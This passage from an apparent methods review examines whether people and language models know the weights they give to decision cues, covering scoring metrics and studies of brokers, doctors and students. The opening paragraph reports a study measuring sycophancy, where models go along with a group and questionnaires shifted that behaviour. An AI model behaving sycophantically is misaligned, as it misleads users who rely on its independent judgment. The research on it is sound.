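Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that self-reports can change behaviour in this way. They gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions, then tested their behaviour in either the same conversation or a separate one. On a test of sycophancy, here the tendency to go along with a group, models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.47 in the same conversation but at −0.07 across separate ones. The questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both setups (a correlation of 0.59), but behaviour in one was unrelated to behaviour in the other (−0.02), so the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour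 it seemed to predict. On a test of honesty, the correlation between attitude and behaviour fell only from 0.67 in the same conversation to 0.53 across separate ones.

That study did not measure cue weights. Its questionnaires also described particular behaviours, which the models tended to adopt, so the questions may have influenced the models as much as their own answers did. Still, a model that reports a weight of 50 for quiet could then pick quieter flats than it otherwise would. Asking for weights and choices in separate contexts prevents this, and also stops the model from inferring its weights from its earlier choices.

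The question also changes for language models. A person can try to remember the weights they used a minute ago, but a model in a fresh context has no past choices to recall. Plunkett and colleagues therefore showed the model a new pair of options and told it to report how heavily it weighted each cue in deciding, without giving the decision, so the report is about a choice the model may never have made.

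They repeated this with ten pairs for each kind of choice, each in its own context, discarded replies that left out or invented cues, and averaged the rest. Averaging removes some of the randomness in the reports. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of *m* reports is:

reliability of the average = *m* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two single reports. If *r* is 0.50, ten reports together have a reliability of 0.91. Combining reports helps show whether a model has any knowledge of its weights, but it makes comparisons with people who reported only once unfair. It may also overstate how far users can rely on the model, since they will usually ask only once.

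### Comparing the two sets of weights

The next table scores four possible reports from a judge whose estimated weights are 50 for cheapness, 30 for light and 20 for quiet.

| Stated weights | Correlation with the estimated weights | Log-ratio distance (0 is a perfect match) | Pairs of flats where both sets of weights favour the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 96% |
| 34, 33, 33 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 89% |
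| 90, 7, 3 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 83% |
| 20, 30, 50 | −0.93 | 0.43 | 78% |

The *correlation within one judge* is highest for 90, 7 and 3, which poorly describes someone who gives half the weight to light and quiet. A correlation depends on the pattern of the weights but not on how far apart they are. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives an extreme example with two cues, in which weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the first judge practically ignores the second cue and the other weights the two almost equally.

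The *log-ratio distance* does take the spread into account. Cash and Oppenheimer used it because weights that must add up to 100 are not free to vary independently, which can distort correlations between two sets of them. They expressed each weight as a share of 1, took its logarithm and subtracted the average of that person's logarithms. For 50, 30 and 20 the results are 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. For the reversed report of 20, 30 and 50 they are −0.44, −0.04 and 0.48. With *K* cues, the distance is:

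*D* = (1/*K*) × √(sum of the squared differences)

The differences here are 0.92, 0 and 0.92, so *D* is 0.43. Because the calculation uses ratios, halving a weight of 10 counts as much as halving a weight of 60. The report of 90, 7 and 3 scores so badly because it makes cheapness 30 times as important as quiet instead of two and a half times. Zero has no logarithm, so Cash and Oppenheimer replaced zero weights with 1%. The penalty for wrongly calling a cue irrelevant therefore depends partly on that choice.

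The last column gives the *agreement on predicted choices*. It assumes that the flats' differences on the three cues are independent, equally spread and normally distributed. If *ρ* is the correlation between the totals that the two sets of weights produce, they favour the same flat in this share of pairs:

agreement = 1 − arccos(*ρ*)/π

Even the report that reverses the weights of cheapness and quiet agrees with the estimated weights on 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

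Researchers with many judges can instead take one cue at a time and ask whether the people who weight it more heavily than others also say that they do. This *correlation across judges* can contradict the correlation within judges, as it does for these three invented people:

| Person | Estimated weights | Stated weights, first version | Stated weights, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60, 30, 10 | 50, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 40 |
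| Ben | 50, 30, 20 | 55, 30, 15 | 20, 30, 50 |
| Carla | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 30, 10 | 10, 30, 60 |

In the first version, everyone knows that cheapness matters most to them, and the correlation within each person averages 0.97. But Ana cares most about cheapness and reports the lowest weight for it, while Carla cares least about it and reports the highest, so the correlation across people is −1 for cheapness. In the second version, everyone understates cheapness by 30 points and overstates quiet by the same amount. The correlation within each person now averages −0.84, but the correlation across people is 1 for both cues. Cash and Oppenheimer's figure of 0.54 is a correlation across people, averaged over six cues, so an error that everyone made to the same degree would not have lowered it.

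With a single model there are no other judges to compare, so researchers tend to combine weights from many kinds of choice and calculate one *pooled correlation*. Plunkett and colleagues pooled five weights from each of 100 kinds of choice. Pooling can hide errors if the weights are larger overall for some kinds of choice than for others. Suppose a model's estimated weights are 80, 70 and 60 for flats and 30, 20 and 10 for loans, on a scale with no fixed total, but it reports 60, 70 and 80 for flats and 10, 20 and 30 for loans. Both orders are backwards, but the pooled correlation is 0.81 because the model correctly reports larger weights for flats than for loans.

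Signed weights cause a further problem, because a judge can score well by knowing only the directions. Suppose the estimated weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100. A judge who gets every sign right but picks the sizes at random between 0 and 100 has an expected correlation of 0.75. One who gets every sign right and gives every cue the same size scores higher, at 0.87. A high correlation between signed weights may therefore show only that a model can report the direction of each cue's effect. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the signs match and then correlating the sizes alone.

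### Why wrong weights can predict well

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), explains why such different weights lead to such similar choices. A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best predict an outcome. An *improper* one sets its weights another way, such as making them all equal or drawing them at random. Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 random models for each of several prediction problems. They put the cues on a common scale and gave each cue's weight the correct sign but a random size.

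In one problem, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about them. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Equations fitted to these judges' predictions reached 0.50, random weights averaged 0.51 and equal weights reached 0.60. Across all five of the paper's datasets, random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges, and equal weights did better.

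Near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the result. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this. Even *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, although each gives double weight to a different cue.

Dawes was interested in predicting outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to self-insight. If someone's stated weights predict most of their choices, they may know only whether they prefer high or low values of each cue. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, stated weights predicted about 82% of choices in the same session and nearly as many in the other session, where the estimated weights did hardly better.

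This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because before making these predictions the researchers ordered the levels of each cue by the person's own preferences, as estimated from the choices. The stated weights therefore already had the right directions. Equal weights with the same directions, a benchmark that Freedman and Toni used for language models, would be a fairer comparison than guessing.

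How much the weights matter also depends on how the cues are correlated. In the flat example, the correct and reversed weights agree on 78% of pairs if cheapness and quiet are uncorrelated. Agreement rises to 88% if their correlation is 0.6, because a flat that is better on one tends to be better on the other, and falls to 65% if it is −0.6. John and Edwards raised this problem with an experiment by Schmitt, in which three kinds of stated weights matched the true ones as well as regression weights did. The cues had large positive correlations, so the experiment would have had trouble distinguishing good weights from bad ones.

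Their review adds that negative correlations between cues are normal in real decisions. People soon discard any flat that is no better than another on any cue and worse on at least one. Among the remaining flats, an advantage on one cue usually comes with a disadvantage on another. A test of self-insight based on predicted choices is therefore more informative if it uses difficult choices with these trade-offs.

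### How well could a perfect judge do?

Cash and Oppenheimer call their version of the test the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, and they ran three studies with it. The first was the two-session study of home choices, with 239 people. In the second, 825 people each chose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. The third had 220 people and used pop songs.

The repeated sessions of the first study help to interpret the correlation of 0.54. If two measurements are unreliable, they won't correlate perfectly even when the things they measure match exactly. A standard formula gives the highest correlation to expect:

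ceiling = √(reliability of the estimated weights × reliability of the stated weights)

The correlation between the two sessions was 0.76 for the stated weights and 0.47 for the estimated ones, so the ceiling is √(0.47 × 0.76), or about 0.60. The observed correlation of 0.54 is 90% of that. It seems to show only moderate self-insight when compared with a perfect score of 1, but it is close to the highest score these people could have been expected to get on this test.

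The ceiling is approximate. People's answers can differ from one day to the next because 14 choices measure weights imprecisely, people choose inconsistently, or they have changed their minds. If someone comes to care more about schools on the second day and says so, their stated weight and the weight inferred from their choices change together. This lowers both retest correlations without weakening the match within either session, so the observed correlation could exceed the ceiling. People said their weights had hardly changed, with an average of 2.0 on a scale from 1 (exactly the same) to 5 (drastically different), but the study was testing whether this kind of self-report is accurate. Some people may also have remembered the points they gave the day before, which would make the stated weights look too reliable and the ceiling too high.

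Cash and Oppenheimer point out that people may apply their preferences inconsistently because they do not know them well. If so, dividing by the ceiling would correct for some of the ignorance that the researcher wants to measure.

In the second study, they estimated the limit another way. They simulated respondents who chose exactly as each real person's stated weights implied, and so had perfect self-insight and were perfectly consistent. They also simulated respondents who chose at random.

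| Score | Random choices | Real people | Perfect self-insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across people, averaged over cues | about 0 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Log-ratio distance | 0.42–0.46 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Choices where stated and estimated weights disagree | 66–67% | 14–17% | 6–7% |

The ranges cover the four kinds of choice. Perfect reporters reached correlations of only about 0.6, close to the ceiling from the first study. They were completely consistent, so the measurement itself limited their correlations, partly because the hierarchical procedure pulls extreme weights towards the sample average. Across the three studies, no estimated weight was above about 70%, although 8% of people said that a single cue had counted for more than that.

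How close people came to perfect self-insight depends on the score. Using the midpoint of each range, they covered about 80% of the gap between random choices and perfect self-insight on the correlation, about 85% on predicted choices and only about two-thirds on the log-ratio distance. The correlation reliably separated real people from perfect reporters only for homes, while the other two scores did so for all four kinds of choice. A researcher who used only the correlation could easily have concluded that most people know their weights as well as anyone could.

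The third study tested whether the score is related to anything outside the test. People chose between songs described by six cues, such as tempo, length and decade, and reported their weights. In their last choice, the descriptions belonged to three real songs, which they then heard and rated. Only 40% had picked the song they enjoyed most, and this group's log-ratio distances were not reliably smaller than those of the other participants. But among those who had picked a different song, people with larger distances gave up more enjoyment, with a correlation of 0.22. The researchers had not planned to analyze this group separately, though the correlation was still 0.19 with everyone included. Better self-insight may have helped people choose, but carelessness could produce the same pattern by both increasing the distance and leading to worse choices.

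## Early evidence that experts misdescribe their weights

Psychologists long agreed that experts have poor insight into their own weights. As late as 2007, Beckstead called this "a widely accepted finding" in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*. Beckstead's sources included Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review and Brehmer and Brehmer's 1988 review of thirty years of policy capturing. But some of the studies behind this view were very small, and one that researchers still cite had only two judges.

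### Two stockbrokers and 128 companies

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968; journal version 1969), Slovic studied two young brokers, each with about three years' experience. Slovic asked Broker A for the smallest set of facts on which the broker could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker picked 11 from Standard & Poor's reports, including a company's near-term prospects, its price-earnings ratio and the trend in its trading volume. Each fact took one of two values, such as "up" or "down". Covering every combination would have required 2,048 companies, so Slovic used a balanced sixteenth of them, or 128.

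Over three weeks, each broker rated the 128 invented companies at home on a scale from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy). The work took Broker A ten and a half hours and Broker B about nine. Each broker then divided 100 points among the 11 cues according to how much each cue had determined his ratings.

When a cue has only two values, its effect is the difference between two averages. Broker A gave companies with good near-term prospects an average rating of 6.70 and those with poor prospects 4.53, an effect of 2.17 points. The price-earnings ratio had an effect of 1.64 and the quarterly earnings trend 1.49, and no other cue had an effect as large as half a point. Broker B relied most on the yearly earnings trend, which had an effect of 2.11 points on his ratings but only 0.11 on Broker A's. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach,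 but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

Slovic plotted the stated weights against the estimated ones but did not calculate a measure of agreement. Broker A's stated weights were "extremely close" to the estimates and Broker B's were less accurate, which suggests that Broker A knew his own weights better than Broker B did.

Even that result depends on how Slovic calculated the estimated weights. He included *interactions*, in which the effect of one cue depends on another. Broker A, for example, preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling but a low one when they were rising. He explained that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings but suggests that a growing company is reinvesting too little. Slovic added the size of each significant interaction to the weight of every cue involved.

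Including interactions between cues can change whether a judge's self-description seems accurate. Broker A called himself a technical analyst, who relies on charts of price and volume, while Broker B called himself a fundamentalist, who relies on earnings and balance sheets. With interactions included, the three chart cues make up 39% of Broker A's total weight and 27% of Broker B's, which fits the labels. Without interactions, the shares are 11% and 21%, and both men seem to have described themselves wrongly. Some of the interactions may be due to chance. Eleven cues make 55 pairs, so about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and five did for each broker. However, two of the five were the same for both men and had almost the same form.

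### The verdict of 1971

In their review, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". Edwards (1971) called the review "magnificent" when he introduced it in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*. Seven years later, John and Edwards reexamined the studies and wrote that the review's conclusions on this point were no longer justifiable, "if they ever were". They also thought that the sentence about serious discrepancies, which Nisbett and Wilson cited in their 1977 paper on self-reports, had probably discouraged research on stated weights.

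One of the studies available in 1971 hardly supports the verdict. Hoepfl and Huber (1970) had people evaluate instructors on one to six attributes. According to John and Edwards, predictions from the stated weights had median correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the evaluations, depending on the problem. The correlations for regression weights were 0.91 to 0.98 after a correction for overfitting, and the stated weights did better in two of the six problems. These results don't show a serious discrepancy, but they are also weak evidence of self-insight, because almost any weights with the right signs predict well, and with a single attribute there are no relative weights to get wrong.

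The verdict combines four claims about judges: they overstate minor cues, understate their reliance on one or two major cues, believe they use more cues than they do, and have less insight as they gain experience. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and a language model might show only some of these failures.

### Minor cues overstated, major cues understated

Hoffman's judges spread their points somewhat more evenly than his regression results implied. Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher found the same in 1970 with people who predicted the economic growth of developing countries from four cues. John and Edwards explain that both studies measured a cue's importance by multiplying its standardised weight by its simple correlation with the judgments. If the cues are uncorrelated, the weight and the correlation are equal, so the product is the square of the weight.

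Squaring the weights exaggerates the differences between them. In the flat example, weights of 50, 30 and 20 become 66, 24 and 11 when we square them and rescale them to total 100 (apart from rounding). A judge who correctly reported 50, 30 and 20 would seem to understate cheapness by 16 points and overstate quiet by 9.

Slovic measured a factor's weight in two ways: by how much it changed a broker's ratings, and by its share of the variance, which depends on the square of that change. Near-term prospects changed Broker A's ratings six times as much as the trend in profit margins did, but accounted for 37 times as much of the variance. Both brokers' stated weights were far from the squared measure. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the unsquared one, arguing that experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That argument is circular if the question is whether experts have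 such insight.

Brehmer and Qvarnström (1976) avoided this problem by telling people how important two cues should be relative to each other, then examining their judgments. John and Edwards report that the slopes, meaning the change in the judgment per unit of each cue, matched the instructions better than the shares of variance did. People therefore seem to mean something like a slope when they talk about importance, so a fair test should compare their reports with slopes. Brehmer and Qvarnström concluded that the judges in the older studies had known their policies after all.

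When judges divide a fixed 100 points among cues, overstating one cue means understating another, so a researcher who reports both errors has found only one. Researchers could measure the errors separately by asking how many points the judge's rating would rise if a company's prospects went from poor to good, since the answers for different cues wouldn't have to add up to a fixed total.

The points scale may also produce the error by itself, since nobody can give a cue fewer than zero points. Suppose a cue deserves 2 points, and the judge is equally likely to aim 5 too high or 5 too low. The judge will report 7 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.5. Random mistakes about minor cues therefore tend to raise the points they receive, and the extra points come from the major cues.

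The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks. In several studies, stated weights were flatter than the squared measures, but even accurate reports would have been flatter. Broker B still misdescribed his weights when Slovic used the unsquared measure, but one broker can't establish a general bias.

### More cues claimed than used

According to Beckstead, another robust finding is that people report using more cues than regression reveals. In the study of economic growth, people said they used far more of the four cues than had statistically significant weights in the regression.

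Doctors also seem to overstate how many cues they use. Evans, Harries and colleagues had 32 physicians judge 100 cases with 13 cues and decide whether to prescribe drugs that lower blood lipids such as cholesterol. The physicians also stated the direction of each cue's influence and rated its strength from 0 to 10. Only four cues had significant effects on decisions. As Beckstead summarises the results, physicians said they used the cues that had significant weights, but they also called some cues important that had no significant weight.

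An older study of clinicians found no such excess. Oskamp (1967) had 21 clinicians with doctorates and 24 graduate students judge from 200 personality profiles, each with 13 scales, whether the patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. On average, the judges reported using about as many scales as had significant simple correlations with their judgments. This agreement is hard to interpret because, as John and Edwards note, some of the scales typically correlate with each other at well over 0.80. A scale that a judge ignored could therefore still correlate with the judgments if a similar scale influenced them.

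The studies that did find experts reporting more cues than they used usually counted a cue as unused if its weight was not statistically significant. Beckstead mainly objects that a small but real weight often fails a significance test when there are too few cases.

In an extreme example, Phelps and Shanteau (1978) had seven livestock judges rate the breeding quality of young female pigs. When the judges rated 128 written descriptions with 11 cues, an average of 10.1 cues were significant. When they rated eight photographs twice each, the average was 0.9. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to the correlations among the cues in real animals. But Beckstead recalculated the size of the effects and found that 35 of the 77 (11 cues for each of seven judges) were larger with the photographs. A count of significant cues therefore can't settle whether the judges used fewer cues with photographs,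 though Beckstead's result doesn't prove that they used as many, because estimates from 16 judgments tend to be too large.

The number of significant cues also changes with the significance threshold. When 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe haloperidol based on eight symptoms, they averaged 2.4 significant cues at the 5% level, 1.9 at 1% and 1.0 at 0.1%. Another study had 40 doctors and four experts on medical guidelines make only 20 prescribing decisions each. The experts averaged 1.25 significant cues, and the doctors had between none and five.

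Beckstead works through a textbook case with 30 profiles and six cues. One cue had a standardised weight of 0.295 but was not significant. If that was its true weight, a study of this size would miss it 58% of the time, and ten more profiles would have made it significant. Another cue would have needed about 85 profiles. These calculations assume that the estimated weights are correct, which is in doubt, and Beckstead acknowledges that statisticians have criticised such after-the-fact calculations. They still show that a non-significant result means little in a small study.

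The same arithmetic shows how an honest doctor could seem to exaggerate. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases with 13 uncorrelated cues and uses ten of them. Four cues have standardised weights of 0.37 and six have weights of 0.10, and together they explain about 60% of the variation in the judgments. Each minor cue has about a 30% chance of being statistically significant, so a researcher would expect to find about six of the ten cues. If the doctor divided 100 points in exact proportion to the weights, about 20 points would go to cues that the researcher would count as unused.

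Inconsistency makes this worse, because a less consistent judge can seem to use fewer cues than another judge who gives a minor cue the same weight. Beckstead calculates that with 160 cases and 19 cues, the last cue must explain 0.8% of the variance to count as used if the other 18 explain 90%, but 3.9% if they explain 50%.

Only six of the 11 cues Broker A had chosen as his minimum had significant effects of their own, which Slovic considered especially noteworthy. But even with 128 companies, a cue had to change the average rating by about 0.35 points to be significant, or about a sixth of the effect of near-term prospects, so the analysis could have missed smaller effects. If we also count interactions, every cue except the number of shares outstanding had some significant effect on each broker's ratings.

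People probably say they use more cues than a significance test detects, as several studies found. It is still unclear whether they say they use more cues than they actually do. A language model can judge thousands of profiles, which would make even very small weights detectable. Researchers would need to decide in advance how large a weight must be to count, because with enough cases almost any trivial influence becomes statistically significant.

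### Less insight with more experience

*Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, 1972) extended the stockbroker research by comparing brokers with students. Both groups evaluated stocks on eight two-valued cues and divided 100 points among the cues to state how heavily they weighted each one. According to John and Edwards, each group's average stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks and were still aware of the steps, while the brokers judged more or less automatically.

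The explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile. Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat the experiment as "a methodological illustration" because of limitations in the sample and the cases. Each correlation was calculated from eight pairs of averages. If we treat the cues as independent data points, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time between groups with equal insight.

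Averaging also makes the figures hard to interpret. Cash and Oppenheimer point out that individual errors tend to cancel out, so a group can look more accurate than its members. The students' average may therefore overstate their accuracy. But if brokers differ as much as Slovic's first two did, their average weights will be more even than any one broker's, and small errors will have a large effect on the correlation. That could make the brokers look less accurate than they were.

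The other evidence comes from a field study of job preferences by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford (1971). People with and without job experience evaluated jobs on five cues, and the researchers later checked which jobs they took. These are the results that John and Edwards report:

| Measure | Experienced people | Inexperienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of regression predictions with their evaluations, corrected for overfitting | 0.80 | 0.41 |
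| Correlation of predictions from stated weights with their evaluations | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| People whose actual job ranked first by regression weights | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| People whose actual job ranked first by stated weights | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

John and Edwards think the two correlations support the idea that less experienced people are better at reporting their weights, because the stated weights predicted the evaluations better than regression did only in the inexperienced group. But the groups differed mostly in how well regression predicted the evaluations. The stated weights predicted them about equally well in both groups, and picked out slightly more of the actual jobs for the experienced people. Regression did badly for the inexperienced people, perhaps because they were less consistent or because there were too few evaluations to estimate their weights well.

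This claim has the least support of the four. It also has no exact equivalent in a language model, which doesn't gain experience over a career, but a researcher could test whether a model's reports become less accurate with more training on a task.

### Inconsistent judges and fairer comparisons

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that weak agreement between stated and estimated weights need not mean poor insight, because either the statistical estimate or the judge's description may fail to capture the judge's policy. Inconsistent judgments can make the estimate inaccurate, but inconsistency doesn't explain Broker B's weak agreement. The significant effects explained 85% of the variance in his ratings, compared with 79% for Broker A, whose stated weights were closer to the estimates.

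In a 1973 study by Permut, 14 people rated hypothetical instructors based on ten cues. The rank correlation between the weights each person stated and those estimated by regression averaged 0.55 but ranged from −0.13 to 0.84. Many of the estimated weights were negative, even for qualities that people presumably want in a teacher. John and Edwards suspect that correlations among the cues made the estimates unreliable. If so, some people whose stated weights matched the estimates poorly may have described their weights more accurately than the regression did.

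Cook and Stewart (1975) provide a more useful comparison because they included equal weights as a benchmark. People evaluated applicants for financial aid on three cues and applicants for graduate school on seven, then reported their weights in seven different formats. John and Edwards give the share of variance in the evaluations that each set of weights explained:

| Weights | Financial aid, three cues | Graduate school, seven cues |
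|---|---|---|
| Equal | 62% | 39% |
| Stated, averaged over the seven formats | 74% | 53% |
| Regression, corrected for overfitting | 80% | 66% |

With three cues, the stated weights achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that regression offered over equal weights, and with seven cues they achieved about half. These people knew more than whether each cue should count for or against, but their stated weights still missed part of what regression could recover from their judgments.

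## Later evidence that people know more

People who divide 100 points among the inputs inaccurately may still know a good deal about how they weight them. From the late 1980s, researchers began to change the test. Some asked for a different kind of answer, some fitted a more flexible equation, and others gave people feedback on their judgments. The first two changes made people look much better informed than the 1971 review had suggested.

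### Picking out one's own weights

To divide points correctly, a judge has to know how much each cue counted and then turn that knowledge into numbers. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) removed the second step by showing people the estimated weights of everyone in the experiment and asking them to pick out their own.

They tried this in 1989 with students who judged job offers on 19 cues. By the usual test, these students had little self-insight. Their ratings of the cues correlated with their estimated weights at an average of 0.20 before they judged the offers and 0.44 afterwards. In the 1992 experiment, 77 students judged possible roommates. Harries (1995) reviews both experiments in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* and reports that people picked out their own weights far more often than chance.

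Suppose a judge's estimated weights are 50 for cheapness, 30 for light and 20 for quiet, but the judge reports 40, 32 and 28, which is too even. The judge can still easily pick out the right set from a display if the other sets are 20, 50, 30 and 30, 20, 50, because only the right set puts cheapness first. Seeing the sets also prompts the judge's memory, whereas people who must answer unaided may leave out whatever they are unsure of, or may not think to ask themselves the right question.

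People can also recognize their own weights while knowing very little about them. Someone who knows only that they ignore noise may pick out their set because it is the only one with a zero for quiet. And if everyone weights the cues similarly, even someone with excellent self-insight may choose the wrong set. This seems to have happened in the 1992 experiment. Stated and estimated weights matched best in the group that saw twelve cues with realistic correlations, but the group that saw twelve uncorrelated cues was better at recognition. Students in the correlated group agreed more in their judgments of the roommates, with an average correlation between pairs of students of 0.58, compared with 0.41 in the uncorrelated group, so their weights were probably harder to tell apart.

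### Doctors and their colleagues' charts

Harries repeated the recognition test with British general practitioners about ten months after they had judged a series of invented patients. Each doctor saw bar charts of 12 sets of weights, one of which showed the doctor's own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. A doctor who guesses has a 3 in 12 chance of including the right chart, so about 7.5 doctors in 30 should succeed by guessing.

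For decisions about lipid-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors succeeded. Seven of them ranked their own chart first, which only two or three would do by guessing. For drugs that prevent migraine, 12 of 30 succeeded. The chance of 12 or more succeeding by guessing is about 0.051, so this result is borderline. Harries reports 0.029, which is the chance of exactly 12 successes. The doctors agreed with each other more about migraine, which made the charts harder to tell apart.

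Harries doubts that the successes show self-insight, partly because all the doctors may have looked for charts that resembled a generally accepted policy. That could explain which doctors succeeded, but not how many did. If everyone looked for the same policy, a doctor's own chart would be among the three closest to it a quarter of the time on average, the same as with guessing. The doctors must have known something that distinguished their lipid decisions from their colleagues', though perhaps only one unusual cue. Those who found their lipid chart had described their weights only slightly better than those who didn't, with average correlations of 0.68 and 0.63 between stated and estimated weights.

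*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), by Harries, Evans and Dennis, reports that doctors were no better at finding the weights they had stated than the weights estimated from their decisions. In three of Reilly and Doherty's four groups, students had been better at finding their stated weights. The students may have remembered some of the numbers they had written down, while the doctors would have forgotten theirs after ten months.

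A second experiment with 30 doctors suggests that their reports of how important a cue was came from how often they looked at it. The computer hid all 13 cues about a patient until the doctor chose to reveal them, so the researchers could count how often each doctor looked at each one. Harries's thesis gives figures for 19 doctors whose policies had stayed similar since an earlier task, in which they had rated the importance of the cues. Those ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often the doctors looked at a cue, 0.46 with its estimated weight in the second experiment, and 0.55 with its estimated weight in the earlier task.

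The doctors may therefore have reported what they paid attention to and assumed that it had influenced them. But they may also have had an idea of which facts ought to matter, and used that idea both to decide what to look at and to rate the cues.

### What makes a test of awareness fair

Sher and Winkielman (2014) explain that researchers infer an unconscious influence when people's behaviour suggests one underlying process and their reports describe another. A poor measure of what people know can therefore make an influence look unconscious.

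*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) proposes four criteria for a fair test. The last column gives examples of how they apply to cue weights.

| Criterion | Requirement | How a test of self-insight could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the judgments should not affect the report either | A doctor gives points to a cue because colleagues would expect it |
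| Relevance | The question should concern the information behind the judgments | The researcher asks how much rent matters in general, not over the range of rents in the profiles |
| Immediacy | The report should come during the judgments or soon after | The researcher asks ten months later |
| Sensitivity | The conditions should help people retrieve what they know | The researcher asks for exact points with no examples or reminders |

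Rakow argues that tests of self-insight may fail two criteria in particular, relevance and sensitivity. A test that fails them doesn't settle whether people know their weights. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues make a similar point about the whole debate in *Why decision making may not require awareness*. They accept that research has not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist.

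Experiments in which people learn to predict an outcome from partly reliable cues show how much the measures matter. Earlier researchers had claimed that people could learn to predict well without knowing how the cues worked or how they were using them. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), by Lagnado, Newell and colleagues, reports three experiments that tested this claim with four cues and new measures of both kinds of knowledge. People learned the task and accurately described both the cues and their own judgments.

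The researchers also used *rolling regression*, which fits the equation to a moving window of recent judgments instead of the whole session. This matters when people are still learning. If the weight of a cue rises steadily from 0 to 40, a single equation for the whole session will put it at about 20, and someone who correctly reports 40 at the end will seem to be reporting double the actual weight. Judges with settled policies don't have this problem, so the result applies more to learners than to experts.

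### Allowing for shortcuts

Early researchers usually fitted the same kind of weighted sum to everyone. Morris and colleagues instead compared six ways each person might have made their choices. One was the full weighted sum. The other five used at least one of three shortcuts: deciding on a single cue, giving equal weight to every cue that counts, and noting which option is better on each cue but not by how much.

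These methods can lead to different choices even when cheapness is the most important cue in all of them. In the first table of flats, full weighing with weights of 50 for cheapness, 30 for light and 20 for quiet puts flat B ahead of flat A by 3 points. Someone who decides on cheapness alone picks A. Someone who keeps the three weights but notes only which flat is better on each cue finds a tie, because A gets 50 points for cheapness and B gets 30 for light and 20 for quiet.

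Each person in the experiments made 100 choices between two options described by nine cues. Studies 1A and 1B used homes to rent. Everyone in 1A saw the same pairs, while each person in 1B got a new set, to check whether the first results depended on the particular pairs. Study 2 used real films described by cues such as plot and dialogue, and people had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it.

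Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each cue, ticked the cues they had cared about and named the one they had used most. They also said which direction they preferred on each cue and whether they had used each shortcut.

| Result | Study 1A, homes | Study 1B, homes | Study 2, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation within each person | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
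| The same, without people who used a single cue | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for the three heaviest cues | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who were right about all three shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who used a single cue don't explain the high scores, even though they could get a perfect correlation just by naming that cue. They made up about half the people in the home studies and 15% in the film study, but leaving them out lowered the averages by only 0.04 or 0.05. Knowing which cues to ignore doesn't explain the scores either, since people in the home studies did nearly as well on their three heaviest cues, though people in the film study did less well.

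The correlations may still overstate how well people knew their own weights. The weights had signs, so people got some credit for knowing whether a cue counted for or against an option. The scoring may also have been generous to people who used a single cue. Morris and colleagues combined the three kinds of report using the same averaging procedure as for the six fitted methods. If they took each method's probability from the person's choices, as their description suggests, someone who had chosen by rent alone would have scored well for naming rent, even after claiming to care about five other cues. They say that other analyses of the weights gave similar results.

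It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from allowing for shortcuts. Full weighing best described only 40% of people, so the old assumption was wrong for most of them. But Cash and Oppenheimer fitted a weighted sum to everyone and still found correlations close to the highest their test could produce. Morris and colleagues also collected far more choices per person and told people to watch how they chose, both of which could have raised the scores.

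People knew less about their method than about their weights. They had some knowledge of it, since those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who had not. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three shortcuts, well above the one in six expected from random guessing among the six methods. But random guessing is a weak comparison. If full weighing was the right answer for 40% of people, someone who always denied using any shortcut would have been right about 40% of the time, close to the 39% that people averaged across the three studies.

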